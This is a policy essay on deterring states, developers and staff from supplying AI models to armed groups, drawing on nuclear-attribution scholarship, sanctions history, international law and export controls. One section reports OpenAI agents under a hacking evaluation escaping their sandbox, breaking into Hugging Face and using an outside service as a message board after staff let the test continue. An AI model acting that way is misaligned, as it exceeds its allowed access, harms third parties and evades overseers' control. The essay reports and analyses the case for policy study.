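Nuclear strategists have long debated how to trace a weapon to its supplier. Levi, in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, treats identifying the origin of nuclear material as essential to holding governments responsible. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* warns against relying heavily on this ability to deter states, though it supports improving it. Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, make the best-known case for optimism. They argue that a state would give terrorists a bomb only if it expected to remain anonymous, since a state that didn't mind retaliation could launch the attack itself. They then try to show that a state that supplied a bomb would be identified.

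No terrorist has ever set off a nuclear weapon, so Lieber and Press examined a decade of conventional attacks. Investigators traced 73 per cent of the attacks that killed more than 100 people, compared with 40 per cent of those that killed four or fewer. In the United States or on the territory of a major ally, they traced 97 per cent of attacks that killed ten or more. Lieber and Press attribute this pattern to governments searching harder when more people have died.

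The 97 per cent figure represents 36 of 37 attacks, according to *The Sham of All Fears*, Lieber and Press's summary of their article. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 86 per cent. The figure also measures only how often investigators identified the group, not its sponsor. Lieber and Press rely on an argument rather than a count to link the two. They argue that a state would entrust a bomb only to a capable group it had worked with for years, because the state's survival would depend on the group keeping the secret. Few established groups have state sponsors, and most of those have only one or two. Of the countries that sponsor terrorism, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. Investigators would therefore start with a very short list of possible sponsors.

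Critics mostly accepted this argument but thought it covered too little. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, in *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013), agrees that a deliberate handoff is very unlikely, but thinks terrorists are more likely to steal material and build a bomb themselves. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, also finds the argument persuasive, but notes that it assumes the source is a state, when an individual such as the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan might supply the material instead.

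A reader of Lieber and Press's summary asked what would happen if part of a government, such as Pakistan's military intelligence service, acted on its own. Press answered with an imaginary briefing in which an official advises Iran's supreme leader to bomb Israel through Hezbollah and blame a rogue commander. He predicted that the leader would have the official hanged. This is a good answer about leaders who plan to use such an excuse, but it does not address an agency that acts without asking its leader. Press accepted that a real rogue commander would be a danger, though not the one he and Lieber had studied.

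Another reader asked how many of the attributions depended on the terrorists' own admissions. Press had already pointed out that the United States identified al-Qaeda as responsible for the attacks of 11 September 2001 before the group claimed them, but that is only one case. The question also matters for tracing suppliers, because a group that wants credit for an attack has no obvious reason to say who helped it.

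### Where the argument breaks for AI

Lieber and Press's list of suspects is short because few states can supply a nuclear bomb, whereas anyone can supply an open-weight model. The list for an AI capability would be short only if a few laboratories or governments had it and nobody had published it. That might be true of the most dangerous models until other developers caught up.

A militia has few sponsors, whether it uses AI or rockets. But a capable model, unlike a nuclear bomb, need not have come from a state, so evidence that Iran pays and arms Hezbollah would not show that Iran had supplied the model Hezbollah used. The argument about trust is also weaker, because a government can risk a less reliable partner if it expects others to blame an anonymous download than if its survival depends on the partner's silence.

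Identical copies of a model are harder to trace to a supplier than nuclear material, which is rare and has a physical composition that can help investigators find where it was made. The copies contain nothing to show which holder they came from, and when someone steals one, nothing is missing from the holder's stocks.

Deadlier attacks should prompt more investigative effort when AI is involved, too. A mass-casualty attack would lead to an enormous search whatever technology the attackers had used, and investigators would probably find the group. They would be less likely to succeed after a series of cyberattacks that killed nobody. They might also examine a biological attack for months without learning that a model had helped plan it.

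These gaps compound because investigators must succeed at every step. Suppose they find the group 97 per cent of the time. If they do, they have an 80 per cent chance of discovering that it used AI, then an 80 per cent chance of identifying the model, then a 50 per cent chance of identifying the supplier. Only the 97 per cent comes from data, and the other numbers are generous guesses. The overall chance of identifying the supplier is 0.97 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.50, or about 31 per cent.

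The most useful part of Lieber and Press's work for AI is their account of how investigators succeed. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, credits phone intercepts, computer surveillance, informants, routine police work and tips from allies far more than laboratory analysis. These methods can reveal who sent a file even when examining the file cannot identify the sender. They work best against a sponsor that does more than send a file, because shipping processors or training engineers involves more people and messages. A government that wants to deter state sponsors should therefore probably spend more on spying on them than on lineage tests.

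### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had transferred a model to a non-state group, but Hugging Face still had to work out what had attacked it and where the attacker came from. The case shows that much of the answer can lie in the model developer's records.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly identified the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents. Although the company had more than 17,000 recorded events to study, it did not know which model the agents used, or even whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. The company also tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It then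 used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own computers.

OpenAI did not yet know that it was responsible either. On 17 July, as a worried customer, it asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted it to unusual activity in its own research systems. While investigating the next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, and they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. It had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) publicly named its models as the source on 21 July.

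The two companies made the match by comparing ordinary security records and did not need a lineage test. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server name by itself, but OpenAI had the records that showed which models were running and why, and it chose to come forward. A company with more to lose might have kept quiet, and a criminal gang running a stolen model would have had no reason to identify itself.

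The same records bear on whether OpenAI was negligent. In its later technical report, OpenAI disclosed that a monitoring tool had detected suspicious activity on 27 June, nearly two weeks before the agents began attacking Hugging Face. Staff traced it to a hacking evaluation in which agents were using a software service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. An outsider judging whether OpenAI took enough care would need to know about that decision, which Hugging Face's logs could not have revealed. A negligence doctrine would therefore depend on evidence that the accused supplier holds and may prefer to delete.

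### False flags, delay and secret evidence

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) predicts that the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Someone could try to provoke such a crisis by attacking an American company with a Chinese open-weight model. A lineage test would identify the model correctly, but anyone who confused its maker with its supplier would then blame China. Using a stolen account can similarly throw suspicion on the account's owner, and it takes much less effort than making one model imitate another. Either tactic raises f, the chance that an innocent supplier is punished.

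OpenAI and Hugging Face found the match four days after the public disclosure. That was fast, but both companies had kept detailed logs and were willing to compare them. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face still had to correct its account of the outside parties on 30 July, to say that the makers of the hacking test had played no part in how OpenAI ran it and that an unknown third party had set up the outside system the agents used. Early mistakes like these would do more harm if a government were already choosing targets. After a biological attack, weeks might pass before anyone was sure the outbreak was deliberate, and a provider might have deleted the relevant logs by then.

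Governments often cannot publish their best evidence. If they reveal an intercepted call or an informant's report, they may lose the source. A provider's logs may contain the private data of innocent customers, including people whose accounts the attacker stole. Lineage tests have a similar problem because Stemma assumes that suppliers do not know which questions it will use. An investigator who published the questions to convince a sceptical ally would show the next supplier how to pass the test.

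Independent experts can examine such evidence in private, but their findings can cover only what they are allowed to see. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to review its agents' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes 27 June, when OpenAI staff decided to let the test continue.

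## Threatening states that supply non-state groups

A government that traced a dangerous model to its supplier would still have to decide how to respond. To deter other suppliers, it would need to have told them beforehand roughly what to expect. A government's declaratory policy is what it says publicly about how it would respond to a given act. For AI transfers, the government would have to decide which acts the policy covers, how explicit to be, what penalty to threaten, how much proof to require and what to promise states that comply. The United States has faced the same choices over nuclear weapons since North Korea first tested one in October 2006.

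### American policy on nuclear suppliers

After that test, President George W. Bush warned that the United States would hold North Korea "fully accountable" for any transfer of nuclear weapons or material to another state or a non-state group. In February 2008 his national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, extended the warning to anyone who supported or enabled terrorists' efforts to get weapons of mass destruction. Levi noticed that "enabling" might include accidentally losing control of a weapon. Hadley also mentioned "overwhelming force" in the same passage, which hinted at a nuclear response.

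The Obama administration repeated the policy in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review. *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* (Litwak, 2016) describes the wording as calculated ambiguity, because the United States threatens retaliation without committing itself to any particular kind. The policy is probably still in force. *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Pentagon policy chief Elbridge Colby told lawmakers he planned no formal review and thought the first Trump administration's declaratory policy was very good. That policy, published in 2018, kept the promise to hold suppliers fully accountable. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that Colby and another official have also said the conditions for using nuclear weapons will not change.

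The threat was soon tested. In 2007 the Bush administration learned that North Korea had been helping Syria build a nuclear reactor. Much of the construction predated Bush's warning, but the warning did cover transfers to states. Litwak recounts that the administration had doubts about its intelligence and took no military action, and that Israel bombed the site instead. North Korea's leaders could reasonably have concluded that Washington might do very little to hold them "fully accountable."

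### Leaks and wilful inaction

Threatening a state that deliberately gives terrorists a bomb is fairly uncontroversial. The dispute is over a negligence doctrine, which would also hold a state responsible for a bomb it had failed to guard.

A 2008 essay from the Hoover Institution makes the broadest proposal, "expanded deterrence", which would threaten anyone whose support, complicity or gross negligence made a catastrophic attack possible, including those who knew of a plot and chose to do nothing. The essay notes that American law already holds some hosts liable when their guests drive home drunk, and that English communities were once held responsible for robberies their watchmen failed to prevent. Its main example is north-western Pakistan, where it predicts the threat would work on people sheltering al-Qaeda and on intelligence officers who had protected the group.

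Litwak quotes a similar argument from the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, who finds it hard to imagine Pakistan ignoring another A. Q. Khan if it expected that investigators would trace the material and that Pakistan would suffer for its use. But Litwak's account of the aftermath of the exposure of Khan's network suggests otherwise. The network had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, and many observers doubted Khan could have done this without some official help or tolerance. The United States evidently chose not to sanction Pakistan because it needed Pakistani help to fight al-Qaeda and to uncover the rest of the network. A government that saw this might expect to escape punishment even if investigators found the source.

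Levi thinks a negligence doctrine would do more harm than good. A government that discovers a theft may keep quiet and hope that nothing happens, because if it expects retaliation for an attack with the stolen material, reporting the theft amounts to a confession. Other countries then lose their chance to recover the material. After an attack, the same fear could stop the government from helping to prevent a second one.

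Threats also discourage states from accepting help with security. According to Litwak, Pakistan took about $100 million of American aid to protect its nuclear arsenal but never let American experts into the sites. Some of its officials considered the United States a greater danger to the arsenal than terrorists. Levi adds that Russia and Pakistan already had terrorist enemies of their own, who gave them a better reason to guard their weapons than any American threat could.

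A state is probably more tempted to hide the theft of an AI model than the theft of a bomb. Suppose investigators would have a 60 per cent chance of identifying a state that hid a theft, but would be certain to identify one that reported it. If the punishment after an attack were the same, a state that cared only about avoiding punishment would report the theft only if doing so cut the chance of an attack by more than 40 per cent. A quick search for a stolen bomb might reduce the chance that much. Reporting the theft of a model would let potential victims prepare, but nobody could be sure of recovering every copy.

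Levi would explicitly rule out retribution in most cases of lax security. Litwak prefers to leave the threat vague, so that Pakistan has one more reason to be careful, and accepts that threats and cooperation will always be in tension. For AI, it would make more sense to punish concealment than the leak itself. A state would face no penalty if it promptly reported a theft and helped to contain it, but would be punished if it hid the theft or had ignored repeated warnings about a laboratory's security. Dunn (2007), in *Deterrence Today*, suggests that officials could prepare a list of urgent security repairs for each country and demand them right after an attack, when they would have the most leverage.

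### How explicit to be

Litwak wants a more explicit threat to North Korea, which he considers the only state that might plausibly sell a nuclear weapon to terrorists. He would tell its leaders that a deliberate transfer could lead the United States to remove them from power by non-nuclear means. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror*, published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, instead recommends a broad and "operationally ambiguous" policy, because nobody knows what form an attack would take or how well investigators could trace it. A president who had promised a specific response might have to choose between attacking on weak evidence and breaking the promise.

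The two recommendations are compatible because a government can give one dangerous state a specific warning while keeping its general policy vague. Even Litwak's warning only describes what the United States *could* do.

An AI policy would need to define the forbidden act more explicitly than a nuclear one. A nuclear bomb is easy to identify, but AI models differ by degree, and a militia might use the same model to translate leaflets and to write guidance software. Sponsors would probably interpret a ban on supplying "dangerous AI" in their own favour. A clearer policy would forbid knowingly giving a group the weights of any model above a stated level of hacking or biological ability. Sponsors might then supply models just below that threshold, and officials would have to move it as publicly available models improved. Officials could still be vague about how they would respond to a violation.

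### Penalties, proof and promises

Levi disagrees with Litwak about removing the regime. He would threaten North Korea with substantial force against military targets, but probably not with nuclear weapons or regime change. Leaders who expect to lose power have little reason to hold back a counterattack or to help recover any other bombs they have supplied. Levi's threat is less frightening than Litwak's before a transfer, but safer to carry out afterwards. The supplier's cooperation would be worth less after an AI transfer, because recovering one copy of a model would leave any others in place, but the supplier could still identify the recipients and explain what else it had given them.

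Dunn would aim the threat at a state's leaders and spare its population. He argues that such leaders care far more about their own lives and power than about their people, and that other governments would find a targeted response easier to believe. Targeting leaders also suits AI transfers, because a few officials could arrange them without most of their government knowing.

Levi thinks the United States should announce that it might retaliate on "compelling but imperfect evidence", because otherwise a supplier could feel safe as long as some doubt remained. He also recommends agreeing in advance with Japan and South Korea on how to decide whether North Korea was the source, since those two countries would suffer most from a North Korean counterattack. The Hoover essay is less consistent, arguing that investigators can be thorough after an attack because they have no deadline, but also that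 parts of the retaliation should begin quickly, before political will fades.

A government could avoid some of this difficulty by requiring more evidence for harsher penalties. It might expel diplomats over a probable match but require much stronger evidence before using force. But a president who had promised rapid retaliation would face pressure to act before investigators had ruled out that the group stole the model or downloaded it from a public site.

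Libya shows why states may doubt a promise of safety. Litwak argues that Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003 partly because the Bush administration tacitly assured Muammar Qaddafi that it would not seek to overthrow him if he stopped supporting terrorism and pursuing such weapons. Without that assurance, Qaddafi would have had no reason to disarm. But in 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow him. NATO intervened in response to his attacks on the uprising, but North Korea's foreign ministry publicly cited the intervention as proof that disarming had been a mistake. A promise not to punish a state for reporting an AI leak would be easier to keep, because it requires much less of the government making it.

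### The record of arming proxies

Threats have done little to stop Iran from arming its allies. It has supplied Hezbollah with rockets and missiles for decades. In July 2006 Hezbollah hit an Israeli warship with an anti-ship missile from Iran and killed four sailors. Israel fought Hezbollah in Lebanon but did not attack Iran. Dunn notes that the United States traced sophisticated roadside bombs in Iraq to Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

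The Houthis in Yemen received Iranian missiles and drones despite an arms embargo that the UN Security Council imposed in 2015. A UN panel of experts examined missiles that the Houthis had fired at Saudi Arabia and reported in January 2018 that they were of Iranian origin. The panel found that Iran had broken the embargo by failing to prevent the supply. This was much like a finding of negligence, and the panel did not need to prove who had sent the missiles. Russia then vetoed a resolution criticising Iran. In September 2019 drones and missiles struck Saudi oil facilities and briefly halted about half of the country's production. The Houthis claimed the attack, but the United States blamed Iran directly and responded mainly with sanctions.

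In March 2025 President Trump threatened Iran in unusually explicit terms, saying that he would treat every shot the Houthis fired as coming from Iran and that Iran would suffer the consequences. In May, after weeks of American air strikes on Yemen, the United States and the Houthis agreed to a truce. In June American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites because of its nuclear programme, rather than its support for the Houthis. In July Yemeni forces opposed to the Houthis seized about 750 tonnes of weapons that the US military described as Iranian.

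Iran denies arming the Houthis, but few governments believe it, so poor attribution does not explain why the threats failed. Iran gained a good deal from its proxies and had reason to expect its enemies to strike them first. It was also so heavily sanctioned that further sanctions would hurt it relatively little. Better tracing of AI models would not solve these problems.

Punishment can also provoke a sponsor. In April 1986 the United States bombed Libya after intercepted messages linked it to the bombing of a Berlin nightclub. Britain had let American bombers use its bases, and Libya then sent large shipments of weapons to the Irish Republican Army, which was fighting Britain. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Scotland and killed 270 people. A Scottish court later convicted a Libyan intelligence officer for the bombing.

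Turkey had more success with Syria in 1998. For years, Syria had sheltered Abdullah Öcalan, leader of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, an armed group fighting the Turkish state. Turkey massed troops near the border, threatened war and demanded that Syria stop supporting the group. Within weeks, Syria had expelled Öcalan and signed an agreement to end its support. Turkey had a much stronger army next door, and Syria could meet Turkey's main demand in a way that anyone could see. A state that shared an AI model file with a group could not prove in the same way that it had stopped.

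### Why sponsors hold back

States arm proxies because it is an inexpensive way to hurt an enemy without risking their own soldiers' lives. A proxy can also protect its sponsor. Hezbollah's rockets gave Israel a reason to hesitate before attacking Iran. Some sponsors share a group's religion or politics, and others want influence over whoever wins a civil war.

State sponsors have shown more restraint with unconventional weapons. There is no well-documented case of a sponsor giving a proxy a nuclear or biological weapon, or a chemical weapon for a mass attack. Syria armed Hezbollah and had a large chemical arsenal, but no public evidence shows that it gave Hezbollah chemical weapons. In 2017 North Korean operatives did use two recruited women to smear a nerve agent on Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at a Malaysian airport. The women said they thought they were taking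 part in a television prank, and the operatives kept control of the operation throughout.

This restraint is older than the "fully accountable" policy, so American threats can't fully explain it. A proxy rarely needs such weapons to do what its sponsor wants. It might lose them, use them at the wrong time or turn them on the sponsor, and an attack that killed thousands could bring a war the sponsor would not survive. Governments have worried about losing control of less destructive weapons too. The United States supplied Afghan rebels with Stinger anti-aircraft missiles in the 1980s and later paid to get unused ones back.

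An AI model that helps with drone software resembles the weapons sponsors supply freely, and one that helps design a pathogen resembles the weapons they keep, but a single general-purpose model may do both. A sponsor that gives a militia a model for its drones may unintentionally give it biological expertise too, and a later recruit may be more interested in that expertise than in drones. A cautious sponsor could instead offer filtered access to a hosted model, or supply a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. Threatening a milder response to these options than to a transfer of unrestricted weights would encourage sponsors to choose them.

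### Adapting the proposed AI deterrence strategy

The United States has no declared policy on AI transfers to non-state groups. The nearest proposal is for a national AI deterrence strategy, which is meant to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging American AI, or coercing its owners. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written after consultations with more than 20 experts, lists the strategy among the ten most important projects in AI security.

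The strategy would set out in a detailed, largely classified document how American officials should respond to different acts. A short public statement would warn adversaries without revealing all the options. Gekker and colleagues want independent researchers to work out graduated responses first to theft of weights, sabotage, attacks on supply chains and coercion of staff. Government departments would then agree on the policy and on which laws allow them to carry it out. No office currently has that job. The only penalties the proposal names are economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences.

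The two-part design would suit a policy on transfers. The public statement could name the forbidden acts, and officials could agree in the classified document on how much evidence each penalty requires. Gekker and colleagues also observe that the US government can usually identify who carried out a major cyber operation but has more trouble proving it publicly. Officials could use the classified document to decide in advance when to act on evidence they cannot publish.

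The proposal treats American companies as victims of foreign states, but they may be the suppliers in a transfer. The engineers developing missiles in northern Yemen used Claude, an American model. If Washington declared states responsible for any help armed groups get from their companies' models, other governments could apply the rule to the United States. Washington could more easily obey a narrower policy that covered deliberate gifts by governments and leaks that governments conceal.

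Another difficulty, raised by Gekker and colleagues, is that publicly naming AI systems as strategic assets may advertise both their value and their weakness. Militias could likewise learn from a warning about transfers which models are worth asking for. This is a reason to define prohibited transfers by capability instead of publishing a list of models.

### What the law allows

The possible responses range from criminal charges to war, and each has its own legal basis.

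| Response | When international law allows it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Indicting officials or middlemen | When the state has jurisdiction and the accused has no immunity | The accused can stay at home |
| Expelling diplomats, ending aid or restricting exports | Usually at any time, unless a treaty forbids it | Little effect on a state that is already isolated |
| Freezing state assets or suspending treaty duties | Often only as a countermeasure against an unlawful act | The target may retaliate in kind |
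| Cyber operation against the supplier | Depends on its effects; a countermeasure must stay below the use of force | It cannot reach every copy, and may spread or escalate |
| Military force | In self-defence against an armed attack, or with Security Council approval | War, and reluctant allies |

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation to another state but is lawful as a response to that state's own breach. The UN's International Law Commission set out the usual rules in 2001. A countermeasure must aim to restore compliance rather than to punish. It must be proportionate, must not involve force and should be reversible where possible. The state using it must normally demand compliance first, and must stop once the other state complies.

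The rules on countermeasures fit AI transfers badly. A supplying state can stop sending models and pay compensation, but it cannot take back the weights. Once it had done what it could, the legal case for continuing the countermeasure would weaken, even though the group still had the model. A government that acted on a mistaken attribution would itself have broken the law, even if it sincerely believed its evidence.

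The victim would also have to show that the supplier had breached an obligation. A state is generally responsible for a group's conduct only if it directed or controlled that conduct. In 1986 the International Court of Justice applied a strict version of this test to American support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. It found that arming and training the contras did not make the United States responsible for everything they did, but was itself an unlawful use of force. Giving them money alone was an unlawful intervention. No court has decided whether giving a group an AI model is more like arming it or funding it.

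In the same judgment, the court held that supplying weapons to rebels is not in itself an armed attack, so it does not entitle the victim to use force in self-defence. The United States has long claimed a broader right. The Hoover essay bases its case for retaliation on the doctrine of reprisal, which lets a party commit some otherwise unlawful acts to make its enemy obey the laws of war. But that doctrine applies between parties already at war, and most lawyers consider armed reprisals in peacetime illegal.

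The most useful precedent for negligence is a 1949 case about mines in Albanian waters that had damaged British warships and killed sailors. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships. A government that knows its laboratory is passing models to a militia might be responsible on similar grounds. A government that did not know how poor the laboratory's security was would be harder to hold responsible. Security Council Resolution 1540 requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups, but it does not mention AI.

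### Nuclear-armed trading partners

Levi considers it implausible that the United States would attack Russia because terrorists had used poorly guarded Russian material. He finds economic or political penalties more believable but much weaker. Dunn also considers actual retribution against Moscow highly improbable.

China would be even harder to threaten over AI, because it has nuclear weapons and a large share of world trade. In spring 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent, and China restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets. Within weeks both governments agreed to cut their tariffs. Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that the United States would accept similar trade disruption over a model that had reached a militia, especially if the evidence was secret.

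The Hoover essay points out that during the Cold War even an uncertain threat of nuclear retaliation could deter the Soviet Union. But that threat was meant to prevent an invasion of western Europe, which mattered enough that leaders took the danger seriously. A nuclear threat over a leaked model would sound absurd unless thousands of people had died, and it would probably sound absurd even then if the leak was accidental.

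Threats of smaller penalties are more believable. The United States could charge the officials involved, sanction the laboratory or stop buying its services, without trying to punish China as a whole. These measures might deter a laboratory director or a provincial official, but they would have less effect on national leaders who had decided the transfer was worth it.

### A worked example

A supplier is better off not making the transfer when its gain from it, B, is less than (p × r − f) × C + K.

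The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for an AI transfer. Suppose the gain is B = 10, the supplier's own loss is K = 2 and the punishment would cost it C = 40. The chance of punishment after identification is r = 0.5, and the chance of undeserved punishment is f = 0.05. If p, the chance of identification, is 0.6, the left side is:

(0.6 × 0.5 − 0.05) × 40 + 2 = 12

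This is more than 10, so the threat deters the transfer. If p falls to 0.3, the left side is:

(0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05) × 40 + 2 = 6

The supplier now does better by going ahead. Deterrence works only if the chance of identification, p, is above 50 per cent. The rough estimate of 31 per cent for tracing an AI attack back to a supplier is well below that.

| Change to the example | Left side | B | Deterred? |
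|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3, and the punishment rises to C = 100 | 12 | 10 | Yes |
| p = 0.6, but the threatener is less likely to act (r = 0.25) | 6 | 10 | No |
| p = 0.6, but false accusations are more common (f = 0.15) | 8 | 10 | No |
| p = 0.3, and the sponsor gains less (B = 5) | 6 | 5 | Yes |

The case with r = 0.25 resembles a threat against a nuclear-armed trading partner. Even if investigators were certain to identify the supplier, the left side would only reach 10, the break-even point. Better tracing could not make the threat effective unless the threatener also became more willing to act. A harsher punishment looks like an easy remedy in the table because the calculation holds r constant. In practice, a government is usually less likely to carry out a more dangerous threat.

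Negligence is even harder to deter. Suppose p is 0.6 and weak security raises the chance of a leak by 10 percentage points. The left side then falls from 12 to 1.2, so a government would neglect security whenever doing so saved it more than 1.2. Only a punishment several times larger would change that, and few governments would believe a threat to inflict it for an accident.

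## Deterring developers, their staff and commercial vendors

Companies are much easier to punish than states. A court can fine a company, a regulator can take its product off the market, and investors and customers can leave, all without risk of war. Courts can also send individual employees to prison.

Companies also rarely want the harm a transfer could cause. A developer earns almost nothing from one more subscriber, so its gain from a transfer, B, is usually what it saves by checking customers less, guarding weights less or launching sooner. A threat has to give the company enough reason to take those precautions, even though nearly everyone they inconvenience is honest. For an employee who copies weights, B is a bribe, a better job or the advancement of a cause, and fining the employer hardly changes it.

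### What each law has to prove

| Law | Who faces it | What someone must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Export control on a listed item | The exporter | The item fits the official description and left without a licence |
| Catch-all export control | The exporter | The exporter knew of a forbidden use, or the government had warned it |
| US law on material support for terrorism | A company or a person | The supplier knew that the recipient was a banned terrorist organisation or engaged in terrorism |
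| US law on trade secrets and economic espionage | An insider, and sometimes the buyer | The owner protected the secret, and the accused meant to benefit someone else economically or to help a foreign government |
| Negligence | The company | It owed the victim a duty of care, took too little care and so caused the harm |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The developer failed to assess risks, secure the model or report serious incidents |
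| California's SB 53 | Large developers | The developer failed to publish a safety plan, follow it or report certain incidents |

The US law against material support for terrorist groups fits cases in which a company knowingly sells to one. In 2022 the French cement maker Lafarge pleaded guilty in the United States to paying the Islamic State and another armed group so that its factory in Syria could keep running. It agreed to pay about $778 million. Prosecutors had to show that Lafarge knew whom it was paying, but not that it shared either group's aims.

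An AI company usually doesn't know that a customer belongs to a terrorist group. In a 2023 case under a civil anti-terrorism law, the US Supreme Court unanimously refused to hold Twitter and other platforms liable for an Islamic State attack, because they had given the group only the services they offered everyone. A company that sells AI accounts to the public would presumably make the same defence, though it would be less convincing if staff had seen warning signs and left the account open.

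A negligence claim does not require knowledge, but a victim who cannot trace the model cannot show that the developer's carelessness caused the attack. Developers can also argue that the attacker's own crime breaks the chain of responsibility. That argument is weaker if the crime was foreseeable, and a developer's published threat reports help claimants show that it was. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to publish less. (Publishing open weights raises separate questions of fault.)

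Regulators can act before anyone is hurt. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers under the AI Act up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and a large developer could save far more than that by neglecting security. SB 53 also requires developers to report unauthorised access to weights only if it results in death or injury, so if a militia stole a model, the developer might not have to report it until someone was hurt.

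### Staff who sell, leak or conceal

Prosecutors have won some convictions under trade-secret law. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI computing systems while working on his own start-up in China. The case of Peter Williams, who ran a hacking-tools business owned by the American defence contractor L3Harris, is closer to an AI transfer. He sold the business's tools to a Russian broker for more than $1 million in cryptocurrency. The broker advertised that it resold such tools to the Russian government and other customers. Williams pleaded guilty in 2025 and was sentenced to just over seven years in prison.

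Both men wanted money or advancement. Someone who leaks for a cause is harder to convict under these laws. The ordinary trade-secret offence requires an intention to benefit someone economically, which a person who gave weights to a militia out of conviction could deny. The espionage offence applies only if the accused meant or knew that a foreign government would benefit. Laws on computer crime and terrorism might cover some of these cases. Prosecutors could also have a weaker case if the employer was careless, since trade-secret law protects only secrets that the owner took reasonable steps to keep.

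Executives may be tempted to hide a leak. In 2022 a jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former head of security, of concealing a data theft from federal investigators. Hackers had taken the records of 57 million people, and Uber paid them $100,000 and got them to sign confidentiality agreements. The charges concerned the cover-up, and a similar rule against concealment would suit both companies and states that leak AI models. SB 53 also protects certain whistleblowers, so managers in California cannot count on their staff keeping quiet.

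### Export controls on model weights

Export controls seem well suited to AI because they require permission before a transfer. In January 2025, under the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *AI Diffusion Rule*, which required a US licence to export model weights, under the code 4E091. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The exemption for closed models was sensible because anyone could download the open model instead. Under the rule, a cloud company that helped certain foreign customers train a controlled model also risked liability for aiding a violation if the customer then exported the weights without a licence.

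Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later, though many later accounts treat the announcement as the end of the control. BIS removed 4E091 in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies therefore spent 18 months under a law for which the government had publicly set r, the chance of punishment, at zero.

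That left the United States without a listed control on the weights of general-purpose models. The November rule concentrates on remote access to chips. It requires a licence to supply advanced processors to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cult or militia running a stolen model might need only one server, so the rule will hardly affect such groups.

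Broader controls can still cover a model, but exporters struggle to tell when they do. In 2026, SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, traced this difficulty to two tests that predate modern AI. Authorities may control software if someone "specially designed or modified" it for a controlled item, and technical information if it is "required" for that item's controlled performance. Under these tests, a targeting model that an arms maker trained on its own labelled images would probably qualify for control, but a general-purpose chatbot probably would not, even if it could help build the same weapon. SIPRI suggests examining each stage of development, because the choice and labelling of training data can show what the developer wanted the model to do. But it accepts that controlling every widely applicable model would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

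Catch-all controls are better suited to preventing transfers to non-state groups because they depend on how the recipient will use an item. For example, they apply to unlisted software meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But the exporter has to know about that use, and customs officers can't see a file cross a border. SIPRI notes that authorities have to rely on audits and digital forensics, and that some researchers do not realise they are exporters. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls function only where there are physical chokepoints. That is about right for stopping the file itself, but too strong for companies with offices and bank accounts, which a government can punish after an illegal transfer.

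### The June 2026 suspension

The first US export control enforced against access to an AI model came in a private letter. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, for selected partners, had fewer. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it would disable both models for all customers. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

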